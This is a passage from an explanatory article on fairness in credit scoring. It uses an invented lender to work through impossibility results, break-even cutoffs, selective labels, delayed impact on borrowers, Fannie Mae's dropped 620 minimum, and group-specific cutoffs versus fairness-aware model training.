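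Comparing only marginal applicants avoids the problem, but they are hard to identify in real data. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) uses the timing of bank examinations to identify them. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 directs regulators to examine how well banks serve their local communities, and banks lend more freely in lower-income areas shortly before an examination. The defaults on those extra loans show how risky marginal borrowers are. On refinanced mortgages, marginal minority borrowers defaulted 6.9 per cent of the time and marginal non-minority borrowers 6.3 per cent. The averages for all borrowers were further apart, at 5.5 and 4.2 per cent. One would expect this pattern if banks applied a similar standard to both groups, but the marginal estimates have standard errors of 2.6 and 1.8 points, so a modest difference is still possible.

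Gaebler and Goel offer a test that needs less data. They prove that if a group is approved less often and its approved borrowers repay more often, the lender is holding that group to a higher cutoff. The proof assumes that the group's share of applicants rises or falls steadily as the score rises. The invented lender's applicants meet this condition, since group B makes up a third of the top band and 71 per cent of the bottom one. However, group B's approved borrowers repay less often, so the test gives no sign of a double standard.

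The assumption can fail when risk varies more within one group than within the other. In another of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a single cutoff approves 50 per cent of one group, of whom 62 per cent repay, and 38 per cent of the other, of whom 67 per cent repay. The test would wrongly indicate discrimination in this case. The assumption held approximately in the data they checked from an online lender, law schools, criminal courts and the police.

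### What no cutoff can equalise

A lender might hope to find some cutoff at which the groups' true positive rates, false positive rates and default rates all match. If the groups repay at different rates, arithmetic rules this out in nearly every case. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, worked out why while studying COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both were right. In lending terms, with π as a group's repayment rate and d as the default rate among its approved borrowers, Chouldechova's equation becomes

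false positive rate = [π / (1 − π)] × [d / (1 − d)] × true positive rate.

The first factor is 5.06 for group A and 2.85 for group B. If the lender matched the two groups' true positive rates and default rates among approved borrowers, group A's false positive rate would still be 1.78 times group B's. The equation comes from counting approved and refused borrowers, so it applies however the lender makes its decisions, including with group-specific cutoffs. With those rates matched, the gap disappears only if the lender approves nobody or approves only people who are certain to repay, and neither is of much practical use. Approving everyone makes the true and false positive rates 100 per cent in both groups, but leaves default rates of 16.5 per cent in group A and 26.0 per cent in group B.

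Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a cutoff. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- People who would default have the same average score in both groups.

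All three can hold only if the groups have equal repayment rates or the score predicts perfectly. The reason takes two lines. Let x be the average score of a group's repayers and y the average score of its defaulters. In a calibrated group the average score equals the repayment rate, so π = πx + (1 − π)y, which rearranges to

π / (1 − π) = y / (1 − x).

If x and y are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is too, so the repayment rates must be equal unless x = 1 and y = 0, which means the score is never wrong. For the invented lender, repayers average 86.6 in group A and 79.3 in group B, and defaulters average 67.9 and 58.8. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if repayment rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

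Caro and Nelson note that equal approval rates also conflict with equal error rates. If group B had the same true and false positive rates as group A at the 80 per cent cutoff, the lender would approve 76 per cent of group B and 80 per cent of group A, because a smaller share of group B would repay.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) conclude in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination, because an accurate score will produce them when risk is distributed differently across groups. They prefer to estimate each person's risk as well as possible and then apply one cutoff to everyone. This approach depends on a good estimate, which calibration does little to guarantee. A bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignore their income and credit history. If minority and white residents of the same neighbourhood default at similar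 rates, the score is calibrated, but the bank refuses creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas.

### Scores that are less accurate for some groups

Real credit scores rank some groups less accurately than others. Blattner and Nelson measured the difference using TransUnion credit records for 50 million people from 2009 to 2017, linked to property records and marketing data. They estimated race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and classed applicants in the bottom quarter of estimated income as low-income. To estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, they checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home equity loan in the two years after applying.

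The tested score, VantageScore 3.0, had an AUC of 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. For higher-income and low-income applicants it was 0.868 and 0.787, though income is not a protected attribute. The substitute for mortgage default is imperfect. Among approved applicants, it picked up only 35 per cent of those who fell behind on the mortgage, and 42 per cent of the people it flagged had fallen behind. A second method used lenders' decisions and the examination loans to estimate the noise in the scores, which is the random difference between a person's score and their true creditworthiness. The standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for non-minority applicants.

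One possible cause of the gap in accuracy between groups is the model, which cannot use race and might fit other groups badly if it learns mainly from white borrowers. Blattner and Nelson tested this by building their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants. Their best model had AUCs of 0.887 for non-minority applicants and 0.840 for minority applicants. When they trained a separate model for each group, the AUCs were 0.887 and 0.839. Giving the groups equal weight in the training data also made almost no difference. Their models' ROC curves were well above VantageScore's for both groups, but most of the gap between the groups remained.

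Much of the remaining gap in accuracy comes from differences in credit files. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with only one or two accounts on file, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people who had seriously defaulted before. These differences explained 46 to 53 per cent of the gap in accuracy. The rest was concentrated among people with clean records, whose first default may be harder to predict if their incomes are less stable.

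Blattner and Nelson's simulations show that random noise alone can also leave two groups with different default rates at the same score, the pattern Bakker and colleagues found, even if the scores aren't systematically too high or too low. The example of the invented lender assumes that a score means the same thing in both groups, so it treats scores as better calibrated than real ones are.

Blattner and Nelson simulated a mortgage market in which minority applicants' scores were as precise as everyone else's, without changing any group's underlying risk. Minority approvals rose from 37.4 to 45.4 per cent, against 54.5 per cent for non-minority applicants, which closed nearly half the gap. Approvals for low-income applicants rose by less than a percentage point. The simulation assumes competitive lenders and bell-curve distributions of risk, so it is better evidence that noise in scores matters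 than of how much it matters.

Caro and colleagues argue that fair lending law should take account of such differences, which they call differential validity. They imagine a lender that uses an accurate score for one group and tosses a coin for the other. If it approves half of each group, approval rates are equal, but a good borrower in the second group has only an even chance of a loan. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act aims to make credit "equally available to all credit-worthy customers", which they take to mean that creditworthy people in every group should have the same chance of approval. They want regulators to consider validity as well as approval rates when measuring disparity.

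Measuring validity by the true positive rate makes it depend on the cutoff. In a hypothetical example, a lender's score is equally informative about both groups, but their true positive rates differ by 15 percentage points at a cutoff of 80 per cent and by 7 at a cutoff of 65 per cent. By this measure, lowering the cutoff made the lender's decisions more equally valid, although the lender had learned nothing new about any applicant. Approving everyone would close the gap completely. A regulator who wants to know whether a score is worse for one group needs each group's whole ROC curve.

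### Why a lower cutoff can't repair a noisy score

Suppose group B's credit files are so thin that the invented lender can sort the group into only two bands instead of five. One combines the top three bands, with 600 people of whom 88 per cent would repay, and the other combines the bottom two, with 400 people of whom 52.5 per cent would. The score is still calibrated, but group B's AUC falls from 0.78 to 0.72, about the same proportional drop as Blattner and Nelson measured between non-minority and minority applicants.

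At a cutoff of 80 per cent, the lender approves the same 600 people as before. When it lowers the cutoff to 65 per cent, it approves another 120 people from group A and nobody from group B. The adverse impact ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.65, and the gap in true positive rates grows from 15 points to 25. The five-band score would have cut that gap to 7 points. Group B includes 130 good borrowers who belong in the 65 per cent band, but the lender can't tell them from people with a 40 per cent chance of repaying. To approve them, the lender has to lower the cutoff to 52.5 per cent and approve all 400 people, including 190 who will default.

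Better data can lower a group's approval rate. If the lender's cutoff were 50 per cent, the two-band score would approve everyone in group B, but the five-band score would place 200 of them below the cutoff, and the lender would refuse them. *Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) describes this tension, in which more accurate scores for a protected group can widen the gap in approvals, and closing that gap with noisy decisions can make validity worse.

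A lower cutoff can still help indirectly by producing data. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Blattner suggests that banks lend experimentally to some people with low scores and see who repays, as some financial technology companies already do. The lender can then build a better score using repayment records from people it would otherwise have refused. If it reports the loans to the credit bureaus, their files on the borrowers will also contain more information, so other lenders can judge the borrowers more accurately.

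## What a lower cutoff costs the lender and the borrowers

When a lender approves riskier applicants, it earns interest from those who repay and loses money on those who default. The share who must repay for the lender to break even depends on how much it loses on a default compared with how much it earns on a repaid loan.

### The break-even cutoff

Let R be the lender's gain on a repaid loan and L its loss on a default. If an applicant repays with probability p, the lender's expected profit on the loan is

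pR − (1 − p)L.

This is zero when

p = L / (L + R),

which is the break-even cutoff. A lender that wants the highest profit approves everyone above it. Gillis and colleagues derive the same rule, assuming that the lender neither gains nor loses anything on the people it refuses. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the break-even cutoff is 80 per cent. If it costs ten times as much, the cutoff is 91 per cent. The formula contains nothing about groups, so a lender that has accurate probabilities and wants only profit has no reason to set different cutoffs for different groups.

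For the invented lender with five score bands, R is 1 and L is 4. The table covers all 2,000 applicants and gives profit in units of the gain on one repaid loan.

| Cutoff | Loans | Defaults | Default rate, all loans | Default rate, lowest approved band | Profit | B's approval rate ÷ A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 30 | 5.0% | 5% | 450 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1,050 | 75 | 7.1% | 10% | 675 | 0.62 |
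| 80% | 1,400 | 145 | 10.4% | 20% | 675 | 0.75 |
| 65% | 1,720 | 257 | 14.9% | 35% | 435 | 0.87 |
| 40% | 2,000 | 425 | 21.3% | 60% | −125 | 1.00 |

A cutoff of 95 per cent is too cautious, since lowering it to 90 adds 225 to the lender's profit. Lowering it again to 80 leaves profit unchanged, because the 350 new loans break even on average. The lender can therefore lower the cutoff as far as 80 and improve its adverse impact ratio without reducing its profit.

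To get the ratio above 0.8, the lender has to approve people in the 65 per cent band. Those 320 loans lose an average of 0.75 each, which cuts profit by 36 per cent, from 675 to 435. Loans to group A account for 90 of the 240 lost, and the lender has to make them because it applies one cutoff to everyone. Because the bands are coarse, these figures overstate the cost of just reaching 0.8. If the lender could approve 38 per cent of each group's applicants in this band, the ratio would be almost exactly 0.8 and profit would fall by 14 per cent. Whether a lender may reject a cutoff because it costs 14 or 36 per cent of profit is a legal question.

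The most profitable cutoff depends on L, the loss on a default. If good collateral reduced L to 1.5, loans in the 65 per cent band would earn an average of 0.125 each, and the lender would approve them for profit alone. If L were 10, the most profitable of the five cutoffs would be 95 per cent, where the ratio is 0.50.

A lender's L can also be larger than the loss on the loan itself. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2026), Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, can make a lender take back a loan that did not meet their requirements. Many lenders therefore set stricter minimums than the programmes require. A cutoff that looks too cautious to an outsider may be right for a lender that faces this risk.

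### Why small moves cost little

If scores take many values instead of five, the lender's profit changes smoothly with its cutoff c. When the lender lowers c slightly, it adds the applicants who score just below c, and each brings an expected profit of (R + L)(c − c\*), where c\* is the break-even cutoff. This profit is zero at c\*. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) obtains the same result for the slope of a lender's loss.

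The cost of moving h percentage points below break-even is therefore

(R + L) × n × h² / 200,

where n is the number of applicants at each percentage point, assumed constant over the range. With 100 applicants at each point, R = 1 and L = 4, the costs are as follows.

| Cutoff lowered by | Extra loans | Total cost | Cost per extra loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 100 | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| 5 points | 500 | 62.5 | 0.125 |
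| 10 points | 1,000 | 250 | 0.25 |
| 15 points | 1,500 | 562.5 | 0.375 |

Lowering the cutoff twice as far doubles the number of extra loans and quadruples the cost. A lender that starts at break-even can approve a few more people at almost no cost, but each further step costs more than the one before. Extra approvals cost less when more applicants score near the cutoff. If there were 200 applicants at each point instead of 100, the lender could make the same 500 extra loans by lowering the cutoff 2.5 points, at half the cost.

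A lender can also use the gains from a better model to pay for a lower cutoff. In a working paper, *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, researchers at the Philadelphia Fed built a machine-learning model of consumer default and lowered the cutoff for applicants in low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods. They found that doing both could improve fairness and profit compared with existing models. The extra profit comes from the model, however, and the lower cutoffs still bring extra defaults. A lender that wanted only profit would adopt the model and keep its cutoff at break-even.

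### Average and marginal default rates

When a lender lowers its cutoff, the default rate that matters is that of the marginal applicants, the people approved only because of the change. If the score ranks people correctly, this rate is always higher than the average. When the invented lender lowers its cutoff from 80 per cent to 65, the default rate on all its loans rises from 10.4 to 14.9 per cent, but the rate among the new borrowers is 35 per cent. The lender breaks even at a default rate of 20 per cent, so the whole portfolio still makes money while the 320 new loans lose 240. A manager who watched only the average could miss that loss.

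Real marginal borrowers are also riskier than average, as Blattner and Nelson found with refinanced mortgages. This weakens part of Pew's case for looser mortgage standards. Pew notes that delinquencies are near a 25-year low, and cites federal estimates that a crisis like that of 2007–09 would have caused 13.5 per cent of borrowers to default in 2019, compared with 18.4 per cent in 1997. These figures fit the view that lenders are too cautious, but they come from approved borrowers, so they don't measure how applicants just below the cutoff would have fared. Pew's historical evidence is more relevant. Lenders made 1.08 million home purchase loans to people with scores of 601 to 660 in 2000 and only 293,000 in 2024, a much larger fall than the change in Americans' credit scores can explain.

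### Estimating repayment below the old cutoff

A lender considering a lower cutoff can't look up how the people it would newly approve would have repaid, because it never lent to them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, since the outcome, or label, exists only for the people whom an earlier decision selected. The problem doesn't arise with a higher cutoff, because the lender can look up what happened to the borrowers it would have refused.

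At a cutoff of 80 per cent, the invented lender has recorded default rates of 5, 10 and 20 per cent in its three approved bands. It has to guess the rate in the next band. If it assumes the rate will rise by another 10 points, as it did in the last step, it gets 30 per cent and expects to lose 160. If it assumes the rate will double again, it gets 40 per cent and expects to lose 320. The true loss is 240, halfway between the two estimates, but the lender can't work that out from its own records.

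The simplest form of reject inference is to extend the pattern among approved borrowers to scores below the cutoff, as above. Another form, which Blattner and Nelson used, is to look at how refused applicants handled other loans, but this misses many of the people who would have fallen behind on the new one. A lender may also have a few loans below its cutoff because human reviewers made exceptions. Those borrowers probably had something in their favour that the score missed, so they are likely to repay more often than other people with the same score. A lender that relied on them would underestimate the cost of lowering the cutoff.

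Without any assumption about the refused applicants, the lender's result could be anywhere from a loss of 605, if all 320 people in the 65 per cent band defaulted, to a profit of 995, if they all repaid. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, work out what an analyst can still conclude when refused applicants' outcomes are unknown. They measure accuracy by classification errors in each group and unfairness by the gap in approval rates. For some existing decision rules, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the refused applicants would have done. For others, it is unclear from the data whether such an alternative exists. Fewer classification errors don't always mean more profit, since a default can cost several times what a repaid loan earns.

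Liu, Molinari and Velez also show how to get a definite estimate under the stronger assumption that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded characteristics would repay equally often. The method also requires every type of applicant to have had some chance of approval. If a lender has always enforced a strict cutoff, no one below it meets this condition. The method is new, and they have not yet applied it to lending data.

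Test approvals supply the missing data. Suppose the hypothetical lender approves 60 of the 320 applicants in the 65 per cent band at random, and 21 of them default. The estimated default rate is 35 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 23 to 47 per cent. The whole interval is above the lender's break-even rate of 20 per cent, so the lender learns that the band loses money. The test costs about 45, or 7 per cent of the lender's profit. Estimating the rate separately for each group would take more loans. The lender must also wait until the loans have had time to go bad, which takes two years for a typical credit score.

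Random approval also harms some applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues note that learning by trial raises ethical concerns in some settings, such as when a judge decides bail by tossing a coin. In the lending test, 21 people default on loans that the lender expected many borrowers to be unable to repay, while others with the same score get no loan.

### What the extra loans do to borrowers

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a simple model of what happens to borrowers after the lender decides. A borrower who repays gains 75 points on their credit score, one who defaults loses 150, and a refused applicant's score stays the same. The expected change for someone with repayment probability p is

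75p − 150(1 − p),

which is zero at 66.7 per cent. The borrower therefore has a break-even point, just as the lender does. The table compares the two for the invented lender. Its last column adds a different assumption, which Valdrighi and colleagues use in their simulations, that a refusal lowers the applicant's score by 50 points.

| Repayment probability | Lender's expected profit | Effect of a loan on the score, if refusal costs nothing | Effect of a loan on the score, if refusal costs 50 points |
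|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.75 | +63.8 | +113.8 |
| 90% | 0.50 | +52.5 | +102.5 |
| 80% | 0 | +30.0 | +80.0 |
| 65% | −0.75 | −3.8 | +46.3 |
| 40% | −2.00 | −60.0 | −10.0 |

When a borrower's chance of repaying is between 66.7 and 80 per cent, the lender loses on the loan while the borrower gains on average. Lowering the cutoff within this range therefore transfers money from the lender to borrowers. Below 66.7 per cent, both lose. If the invented lender lowered its cutoff from 80 per cent to 65, the average score in group B would rise by 28.5 points instead of 29.3. If it approved everyone, the average would rise by only 16.5 points.

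Liu and colleagues say a policy does "relative harm" to a group if it leaves the group's average score lower than a profit-maximising lender would, and "active harm" if the average falls below where it started. They plot the average change in a group's score against its approval rate. The curve rises as the lender adds people who will probably repay and falls once it reaches people who probably won't. They prove that a profit-maximising lender does no active harm if the ratio of its loss on a default to its gain on a repaid loan is larger than the same ratio for the borrower. In the example, the ratio is four for the lender and two for the borrower, so the condition holds.

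"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" applies its lending model to the Federal Reserve's 2003 credit scores for white and Black people. When a default cost the lender four times what it gained from a repaid loan, requiring equal approval rates led it to lend so much to Black applicants that their average score fell. Requiring equal true positive rates didn't lower their average score. When a default cost ten times the gain, neither rule lowered it, because the lender was strict with everyone. The lender could set a separate cutoff for each group. It lowered the cutoff a long way for Black applicants, who were only 18 per cent of the population, because refusing profitable white applicants would have cost it more. With a single cutoff, a lender would have less reason to go that far, because it would also be making bad loans to the larger group. A given cutoff has the same effect on one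 group's scores in either case.

The result also depends on what happens to people who are refused. If refusal lowers their scores by 50 points, perhaps because they miss the chance to build a credit history, a loan helps anyone whose repayment probability is above 44 per cent. People in the 65 per cent band are then 46 points better off with a loan than without one, so lending no longer harms them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refusal can lower a score but treat the effect as small. They also find that if a lender systematically underestimates one group's scores, it can expand lending to that group further and still help it.

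The figures of 75, 150 and 50 points are assumptions. Lenders and researchers could estimate the real effects by comparing people who scored just above a cutoff with people who scored just below it. The two groups are nearly identical except that one got the loan, so a later difference in their credit scores would come mainly from the lending decision. Credit scores are available for most refused applicants, whereas repayment can't be observed on a loan that was never made. But this comparison measures the effect only near the cutoff, and credit scores omit much that matters to borrowers, such as the home or car the loan paid for and the stress of a default.

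According to Valdrighi and colleagues, later work has mostly supported the warning that a rule that looks fair today may not help the disadvantaged group over time. Their own paper is more hopeful for lenders, finding that approving people slightly below break-even can be profitable in the long run. An applicant at the break-even cutoff brings no expected profit on the first loan. If they repay, their score rises and their next loan is expected to be profitable. If they default, the lender can refuse them next time and lose nothing more. Suppose each repaid loan raises a borrower's repayment probability by five percentage points and the borrower comes back once. Counting both loans, the invented lender's break-even cutoff falls from 80 per cent to about 78.

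In simulations with the same 2003 data, Valdrighi and colleagues varied how many points a repaid loan added to a score. The lender's most profitable cutoff for Black applicants was initially about 655. Its losses on the next round of applications were lowest when the first-round cutoff had been about 620 if repayment added 37.5 points, 580 if it added 75 and 550 if it added 150. These losses exclude what the lender lost on the extra loans in the first round. The lender also gains only if borrowers return to it, and they may instead take their second loan from a competitor that took no risk on the first.

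A lender that judges a lower cutoff by accuracy alone could also mistake harm to its borrowers for progress. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which scores could never rise and fell by 150 points after a default. As the lender approved more Black applicants, more of them defaulted and became less creditworthy. The lender's accuracy improved because it was now right to refuse them, but its profit did not improve.

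### How higher prices replace refusals

So far the lender has charged everyone the same. If it can charge riskier borrowers more, R rises and the break-even cutoff falls. For the 65 per cent band to break even, the gain on a repaid loan must be

R = 4 × 0.35 / 0.65 = 2.15,

a little more than twice what the other bands pay. For the 40 per cent band it would have to be 6.

Suppose the invented lender lowers its cutoff to 65 per cent and charges 2.15 in the lowest band. Its profit stays at 675 and the adverse impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.87, but the borrowers in that band pay for the improvement through the price they are charged. They make up 25 per cent of group B's borrowers and 13 per cent of group A's. Comparing only approval rates would miss this difference in price.

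The higher price also weakens the protection in Liu and colleagues' model. The lender now loses 1.86 times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan, while a borrower's score falls twice as much after a default as it rises after repayment. The lender therefore breaks even when the chance of repayment is 65 per cent, but a loan lowers the borrower's expected score if that chance is below 66.7 per cent. Between those two figures, the lender can profit from loans that lower the borrower's expected score. In practice the price would probably have to be higher still, because larger payments would cause some extra defaults.

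American mortgages already work partly this way. According to Pew, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge higher fees on loans to borrowers with lower scores or smaller down payments, and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages against default, adjusts its premiums for risk. Some lenders pass the fees on, which makes it harder for the borrower to qualify, and others absorb part of them, which makes the loan less attractive to offer. The burden is uneven because an estimated 37.5 per cent of Black mortgage borrowers had scores of 600 to 699 between 2013 and 2023, compared with about 19.5 per cent of all mortgage borrowers.

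Higher prices have not completely replaced refusals. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York covering 2013 to 2025, lenders refused 65 per cent of mortgage applicants with scores below 620, 38 per cent of those from 620 to 679, and 20 per cent of those from 680 to 719. The survey includes only a small number of applicants each year, but refusal rates clearly fall as scores rise.

### Fannie Mae drops its 620 minimum

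A recent change at Fannie Mae shows how hard it is to see the results of a new cutoff. Most mortgage lenders use automated systems to check whether an application meets a programme's rules. Fannie Mae's system, Desktop Underwriter, used to require a credit score of at least 620, or an average of at least 620 when several people borrowed together. The *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) announced that this requirement would end for new applications created in the system from 16 November 2025, and Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) confirmed it. Freddie Mac had already made a similar change, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff* (2025).

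Fannie Mae replaced its minimum credit score with a minimum credit risk standard in Desktop Underwriter, which considers how borrowers have handled credit along with other information from the application. The cutoff now applies to a different ranking, so an applicant with a score of 610 may qualify if the rest of the file is strong enough. According to Mortgage Professional America's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans* (2025), Bill Pulte, the federal housing regulator's director, described the change as big for consumers and small for underwriting.

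The change may have less effect than it appears to. Lenders can keep their own 620 minimums, and some would because of the risk, described by Pew, of having to take loans back. Many applicants below 620 could also already apply for the FHA's standard loan, which requires a score of only 580 with a 3.5 per cent down payment. For them, the change may affect which mortgage they get and at what price, rather than whether they get one.

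The early figures are inconclusive. Inside Mortgage Finance's *GSE Sellers Gradually Expand Credit Box* found that borrowers with scores of 620 to 699 made up 22.08 per cent of the home purchase loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac packaged into securities in the first quarter of 2026, up from 21.46 per cent a quarter earlier, but those borrowers would have met the old minimum. At the end of June, Fannie Mae described the credit profile of its home loans as largely unchanged, with an average score of 753 and 0.58 per cent of loans seriously delinquent, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Purchase Volume Jumps 33% In Second Quarter*. Those averages cover all the loans it guarantees, most of them made before the change, so a few thousand new borrowers below 620 would barely change them. More useful figures would be the number of new loans below 620, who received them,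 and how many went bad. The earliest of those loans will not have a two-year repayment record until the end of 2027.

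## How a single cutoff compares with direct fairness methods

A single cutoff applies to every group, so when the invented lender lowers it from 80 per cent to 65, part of its loss comes from additional loans to group A, which don't help group B. Direct fairness methods avoid this by using data on group membership. A lender can use the data when it makes decisions, by giving each group its own cutoff, or when it builds the model, by training it to produce smaller gaps between groups.

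### Group-specific cutoffs

Hardt, Price and Srebro described the best-known version in 2016, using FICO scores as their credit example. In it, the lender keeps its existing scores.

1. It calculates each group's true positive rate at every possible cutoff.
2. It lists the pairs of cutoffs, one for each group, that give both groups the same rate.
3. It chooses the pair that earns the most profit.

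The invented lender has two pairs that match to within three percentage points. The table sets them beside two single cutoffs.

| Cutoff for A | Cutoff for B | A's approval rate | B's approval rate | B's approval rate ÷ A's | Gap in true positive rates, A minus B | Loans | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 15.2 | 1,400 | 675 |
| 65% | 65% | 92% | 80% | 0.87 | 7.0 | 1,720 | 435 |
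| 90% | 80% | 65% | 60% | 0.92 | 0.8 | 1,250 | 675 |
| 80% | 65% | 80% | 80% | 1.00 | −2.4 | 1,600 | 525 |

With A's cutoff at 90 per cent and B's at 80, the ratio rises to 0.92 and profit stays at 675. No single cutoff comes close to that. But if the lender started from a single cutoff of 80 per cent, nobody in group B gains a loan. The ratio improves because the lender now refuses 150 people in group A, 120 of whom would have repaid, while approving people in group B with the same score. If the lender started from a single cutoff of 90 per cent, which also earns 675, 200 more people in group B get loans and nobody in group A loses one.

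Hardt, Price and Srebro also proposed a stricter condition, equalised odds, under which the false positive rates must match too. The 90 and 80 per cent pair nearly meets it, at 27.3 and 26.9 per cent, because the two groups' ROC curves almost coincide. Default rates among approved borrowers still differ, at 6.9 per cent in group A and 11.7 per cent in group B, as Chouldechova's equation requires. Where one group's curve is lower, the lender can match the groups only at a point both can reach, so it must make worse decisions about the group it predicts better. The usual procedure is to reverse some of the model's decisions at random, with a calculated probability.

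Separate cutoffs are the cheapest way to equalise approval rates when the scores are accurate. Let N be the number of applicants in a group. Approving one more person from group B narrows the gap by 1/N for that group, and refusing one more from group A narrows it by 1/N for group A. If the lender attaches a value μ to closing the gap, it approves a person from group B whenever the expected profit plus μ/N is at least zero, and a person from group A whenever the expected profit minus μ/N is. The best cutoffs are therefore

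B's cutoff = c\* − μ / [(R + L) × N of group B]

A's cutoff = c\* + μ / [(R + L) × N of group A],

where c\* is the break-even cutoff. The order of applicants within each group stays the same. The smaller group's cutoff moves further, as the cutoff for Black applicants did in Liu and colleagues' model.

Separate cutoffs can narrow the approval gap at a much lower cost than a single cutoff. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and each percentage point near the break-even cutoff contains 6 from group A and 10 from group B. Lowering a single cutoff by 10 points approves 60 more people from A and 100 more from B, which narrows the gap by 4 percentage points at a cost of 40. With separate cutoffs, the lender can raise A's by 2.5 points and lower B's by 2.5. This refuses 15 people from A and approves 25 more from B, which narrows the gap by the same amount at a cost of 2.5. The single cutoff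 costs sixteen times as much because lowering it mostly raises both groups' approval rates together.

### Training a model to produce smaller gaps

Ordinary training adjusts a model to make its predictions on past loans as accurate as possible. A lender can add a second aim that uses each past borrower's group during training, then leave group membership out of the finished model. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) describes several ways to do this.

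One is a penalty. A method called the prejudice remover chooses the model that minimises

prediction error + η × PI,

where PI, the prejudice index, is the sum over every combination of outcome y and group g of

P(y, g) × ln [P(y, g) / (P(y) × P(g))].

PI is zero when knowing the outcome doesn't help predict a person's group. For the invented lender's decisions, PI is 0.024 with a single cutoff of 80 per cent, 0.015 with a single cutoff of 65 per cent, and 0.001 with cutoffs of 90 per cent for group A and 80 per cent for group B. The modeller chooses η. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, and raising it narrows the gap but increases prediction error.

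A constraint limits the disparity between groups instead of penalizing it. The modeller picks a rate to compare, such as the approval rate, and accepts only models for which the lower group's rate divided by the higher group's is at least σ. With approval rates and a σ of 0.8, this applies the four-fifths rule during training. One way to solve the problem is to turn it into a series of ordinary training runs that weight some mistakes more heavily than others, a method that *An experimental study on fairness-aware machine learning for credit scoring problem* (Giang Thi Thu, Doan and Le Quy, 2024) attributes to Agarwal.

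Adversarial training uses two neural networks. The predictor estimates whether an applicant will repay. The adversary receives that estimate, along with whether the borrower did repay, and estimates the borrower's group. Each round of training improves the adversary, then adjusts the predictor's weights in the direction

(gradient of the predictor's error) − α × (gradient of the adversary's error),

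so that the predictor becomes more accurate about repayment and less useful to the adversary. Because the adversary already has the repayment outcome, a predictor that scores one group lower only to the extent that it repays less often gives nothing extra away. Training therefore pushes towards equal error rates, and approval rates may still differ. A larger α puts more weight on hiding the group.

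A lender can also change the training data by reweighing it. Each past borrower gets a weight equal to the share of borrowers who would have their group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the share who actually do. In the invented data, 835 people in group A and 740 in group B would repay. If repayment were unrelated to group, each group would have the average, 787.5. Borrowers in group B who would repay get a weight of 787.5/740, or 1.06, and those in group A get 0.94. The lender then trains an ordinary model on the weighted records.

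### Why a group-blind model reorders people within groups

A model that doesn't take group membership as an input can narrow a gap only by changing how it treats features that differ between the groups. Suppose that in the invented lender's 80 per cent band, 150 of group B's 200 applicants rent their homes and 50 of group A's 150 do, and that renting doesn't help predict repayment. A model trained to narrow the gap might add a few points for renting and subtract a few for owning. The lender would then approve the band's 200 renters and refuse its 150 owners.

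The next table compares the result with other ways of making the same 1,250 loans. In the first row, the lender uses one cutoff and approves 200 of the 350 people in the band by lottery. Profit is 675 in every row because loans in this band break even.

| How the lender chooses within the 80% band | A's approval rate | B's approval rate | B's approval rate ÷ A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, blind to group | 73.6% | 51.4% | 0.70 |
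| Model that favours renters | 70% | 55% | 0.79 |
| Separate cutoffs, approving only group B | 65% | 60% | 0.92 |

The model that favours renters does better than the lottery and worse than separate cutoffs, because renting predicts group membership imperfectly. It refuses 50 owners in group B and approves 50 renters in group A who are no more likely to repay. Within group B, a person's chance of a loan now depends on whether they rent, which has nothing to do with credit risk.

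Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley made the general argument in 2018 that, when other features partly reveal group membership, using group data to train a group-blind model changes how people are ranked within each group. They argued that separate cutoffs give a better trade-off between accuracy and equal approval rates. Their result casts doubt on the idea that a group-blind model is the gentler choice, because such a model treats people with identical applications identically but can give weight to features irrelevant to credit risk.

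### What the methods did on credit data

Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, tested separate cutoffs by neighbourhood income. They used credit records from a large national panel for 2000 to 2021 and defined a low- or moderate-income area as one with a median income below 80 per cent of its metropolitan area's. They trained models on two years of data at a time to predict who would fall 90 days behind on any account within two years, and checked the predictions on later data. A default cost the simulated lender four times what a repaid loan earned.

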